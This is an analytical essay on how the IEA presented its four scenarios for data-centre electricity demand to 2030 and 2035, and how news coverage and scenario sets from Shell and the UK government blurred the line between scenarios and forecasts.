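The world's data centres used about 416 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. The highest and lowest cases for 2030 differ by 595 TWh, which is more than that total.

The report's summary has the heading "Electricity demand for data centres more than doubles by 2030", which is true in only two of the four cases. The text below the heading gives 945 TWh for 2030 without identifying it as the Base Case figure. The summary gives the range across the cases only for 2035 (700 to 1,700 TWh). The 2030 figures for all four cases are in a table at the back of the report.

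The body of the report gives the Base Case about four pages and four charts, while the other three cases share about two pages and one chart. The regional tables cover only the Base Case, so an American official can look up the 2030 projection for the United States, 426 TWh, but won't find a Headwinds or Lift-Off figure there to compare it with. Even if she wants to plan for a range, she may end up using that one number.

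The Base Case deserves more attention than a middle scenario added for symmetry, because it rests on the computer industry's projections of server shipments, adjusted for supply limits. The agency also treats it as a forecast, calling it the "central projection" in its 2026 update, so readers are right to take it as what the agency expects. It lies close to the midpoint of the range in both 2030 and 2035, so a reader who simply picked the middle would get about the same number.

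The IEA includes alternative scenarios because energy planners have to commit money before they know how much electricity AI will need. *Energy demand from AI* explains that a company can have a data centre running in two or three years, but power systems take much longer to expand. A planner who prepares only for 946 TWh will build far too little if Lift-Off comes true and too much if Headwinds does.

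Terms such as "base case" and "baseline" do not always mark the expected future across the four exercises. The agency's "Base Case" is its central projection. In a January blog post, Shell (2026) calls Horizon a "reference case" for meeting the Paris climate goal, although Horizon starts by assuming success. The British government's chief scientific adviser hopes that officials will use all five AI scenarios as a "shared baseline".

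### What reporters quoted

News articles differed in how they presented the electricity projections. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that consumption "will reach about 945" TWh by 2030. Energy Digital's *IEA* reported that it could reach the same figure, and added that demand could "soar" to 1,720 TWh by 2035, the Lift-Off figure. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* named the base scenario and also gave the higher share of global electricity that data centres use in Lift-Off.

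In *AI’s energy hunger redraws map of global power demand*, Khattak wrote that consumption could climb "as high as 1,200 TWh by 2035 in the base case". The phrase "as high as" makes the central figure sound like a maximum, although the figure in the Lift-Off scenario is more than 500 TWh higher.

A newsletter article, *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, described all four cases but reported that consumption in 2035 "will range" from 700 to 1,700 TWh. The agency calculated those figures from four sets of assumptions and gave the range no probability, so consumption could fall outside it. Quoting the whole range is better than quoting one case, but it can still make the future look more certain than it is.

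The articles that mention a range or a higher case do so for 2035, as the agency's summary does. Reporters who rely on a summary can easily repeat its choices, so the simplest remedy would be for the agency to print the 2030 range beside the 945 figure in its summary. Five articles are too few to estimate how common each kind of reporting is.

The articles show what information reached readers, but only a study of the readers could show how it affected their judgment. A reader of The Star might treat 945 TWh as a rough guess because she distrusts all energy forecasts, while a reader of the newsletter might remember only the base figure.

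Reporters can still find a forecast in a scenario set that has no base case. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that Shell "has predicted" a significant surge in oil demand driven by AI, and called this a "bold forecast". That contradicts Shell's disclaimer, but it is a fair reading of Shell's key message that oil demand is likely to grow.

Other coverage presented Shell's scenarios as both possibilities and forecasts. SAFETY4SEA's *Shell unveals 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* described all three as ways the world could evolve, under a headline that called net-zero emissions likely. Baystreet's *Shell Sees LNG Boom Through 2030* also named all three, but its headline presents growth in liquefied natural gas as the company's expectation. That headline is easier to defend because all three scenarios reach about 550 million tonnes a year by 2030. They agree mainly because they include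 the same construction projects, so a delay to those projects could make all three wrong.

The British scenarios gave reporters no base case or single number. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) presented them as a range, from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off, which is how their authors wanted people to read them. However, the outlet writes for civil servants, who may be unusually familiar with scenarios.

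### What changed a year later

Two of the four sets already have updates that can be compared with their 2025 versions. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps all three names but rewrites Archipelagos in response to conflicts and economic difficulties. The new version has slower growth, more fossil fuel use and 2.5°C of warming by 2100, up from 2.2°C. Someone who remembers Archipelagos from the previous year and sees the name in a new article could easily assume that the story hasn't changed.

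The IEA (2026) left its Base Case for 2030 almost unchanged, at about 950 TWh, despite a boom in data centre investment, because it judged that equipment shortages and slow grid connections would limit growth. For the same reason, it moved Lift-Off closer to the Base Case in the years before 2030. For the years after 2030, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* raises the prospect of a higher case than any it has published, which is another reason not to treat the top of the range as a limit.

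The agency estimates that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, which it describes as in line with its projections. Over the six years to 2030, average annual growth is about 8% in Headwinds, 11% in High Efficiency, 15% in the Base Case and 20% in Lift-Off. The 17% falls between the Base Case and Lift-Off, but one year is weak evidence because growth can vary from year to year.

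The 17% is also an estimate. Few governments require companies to report how much electricity their data centres use, so the IEA uses a model to calculate past consumption as well as future consumption. If the IEA overestimates how busy servers are, for example, its figures for both will be too high, and they could still agree with each other.
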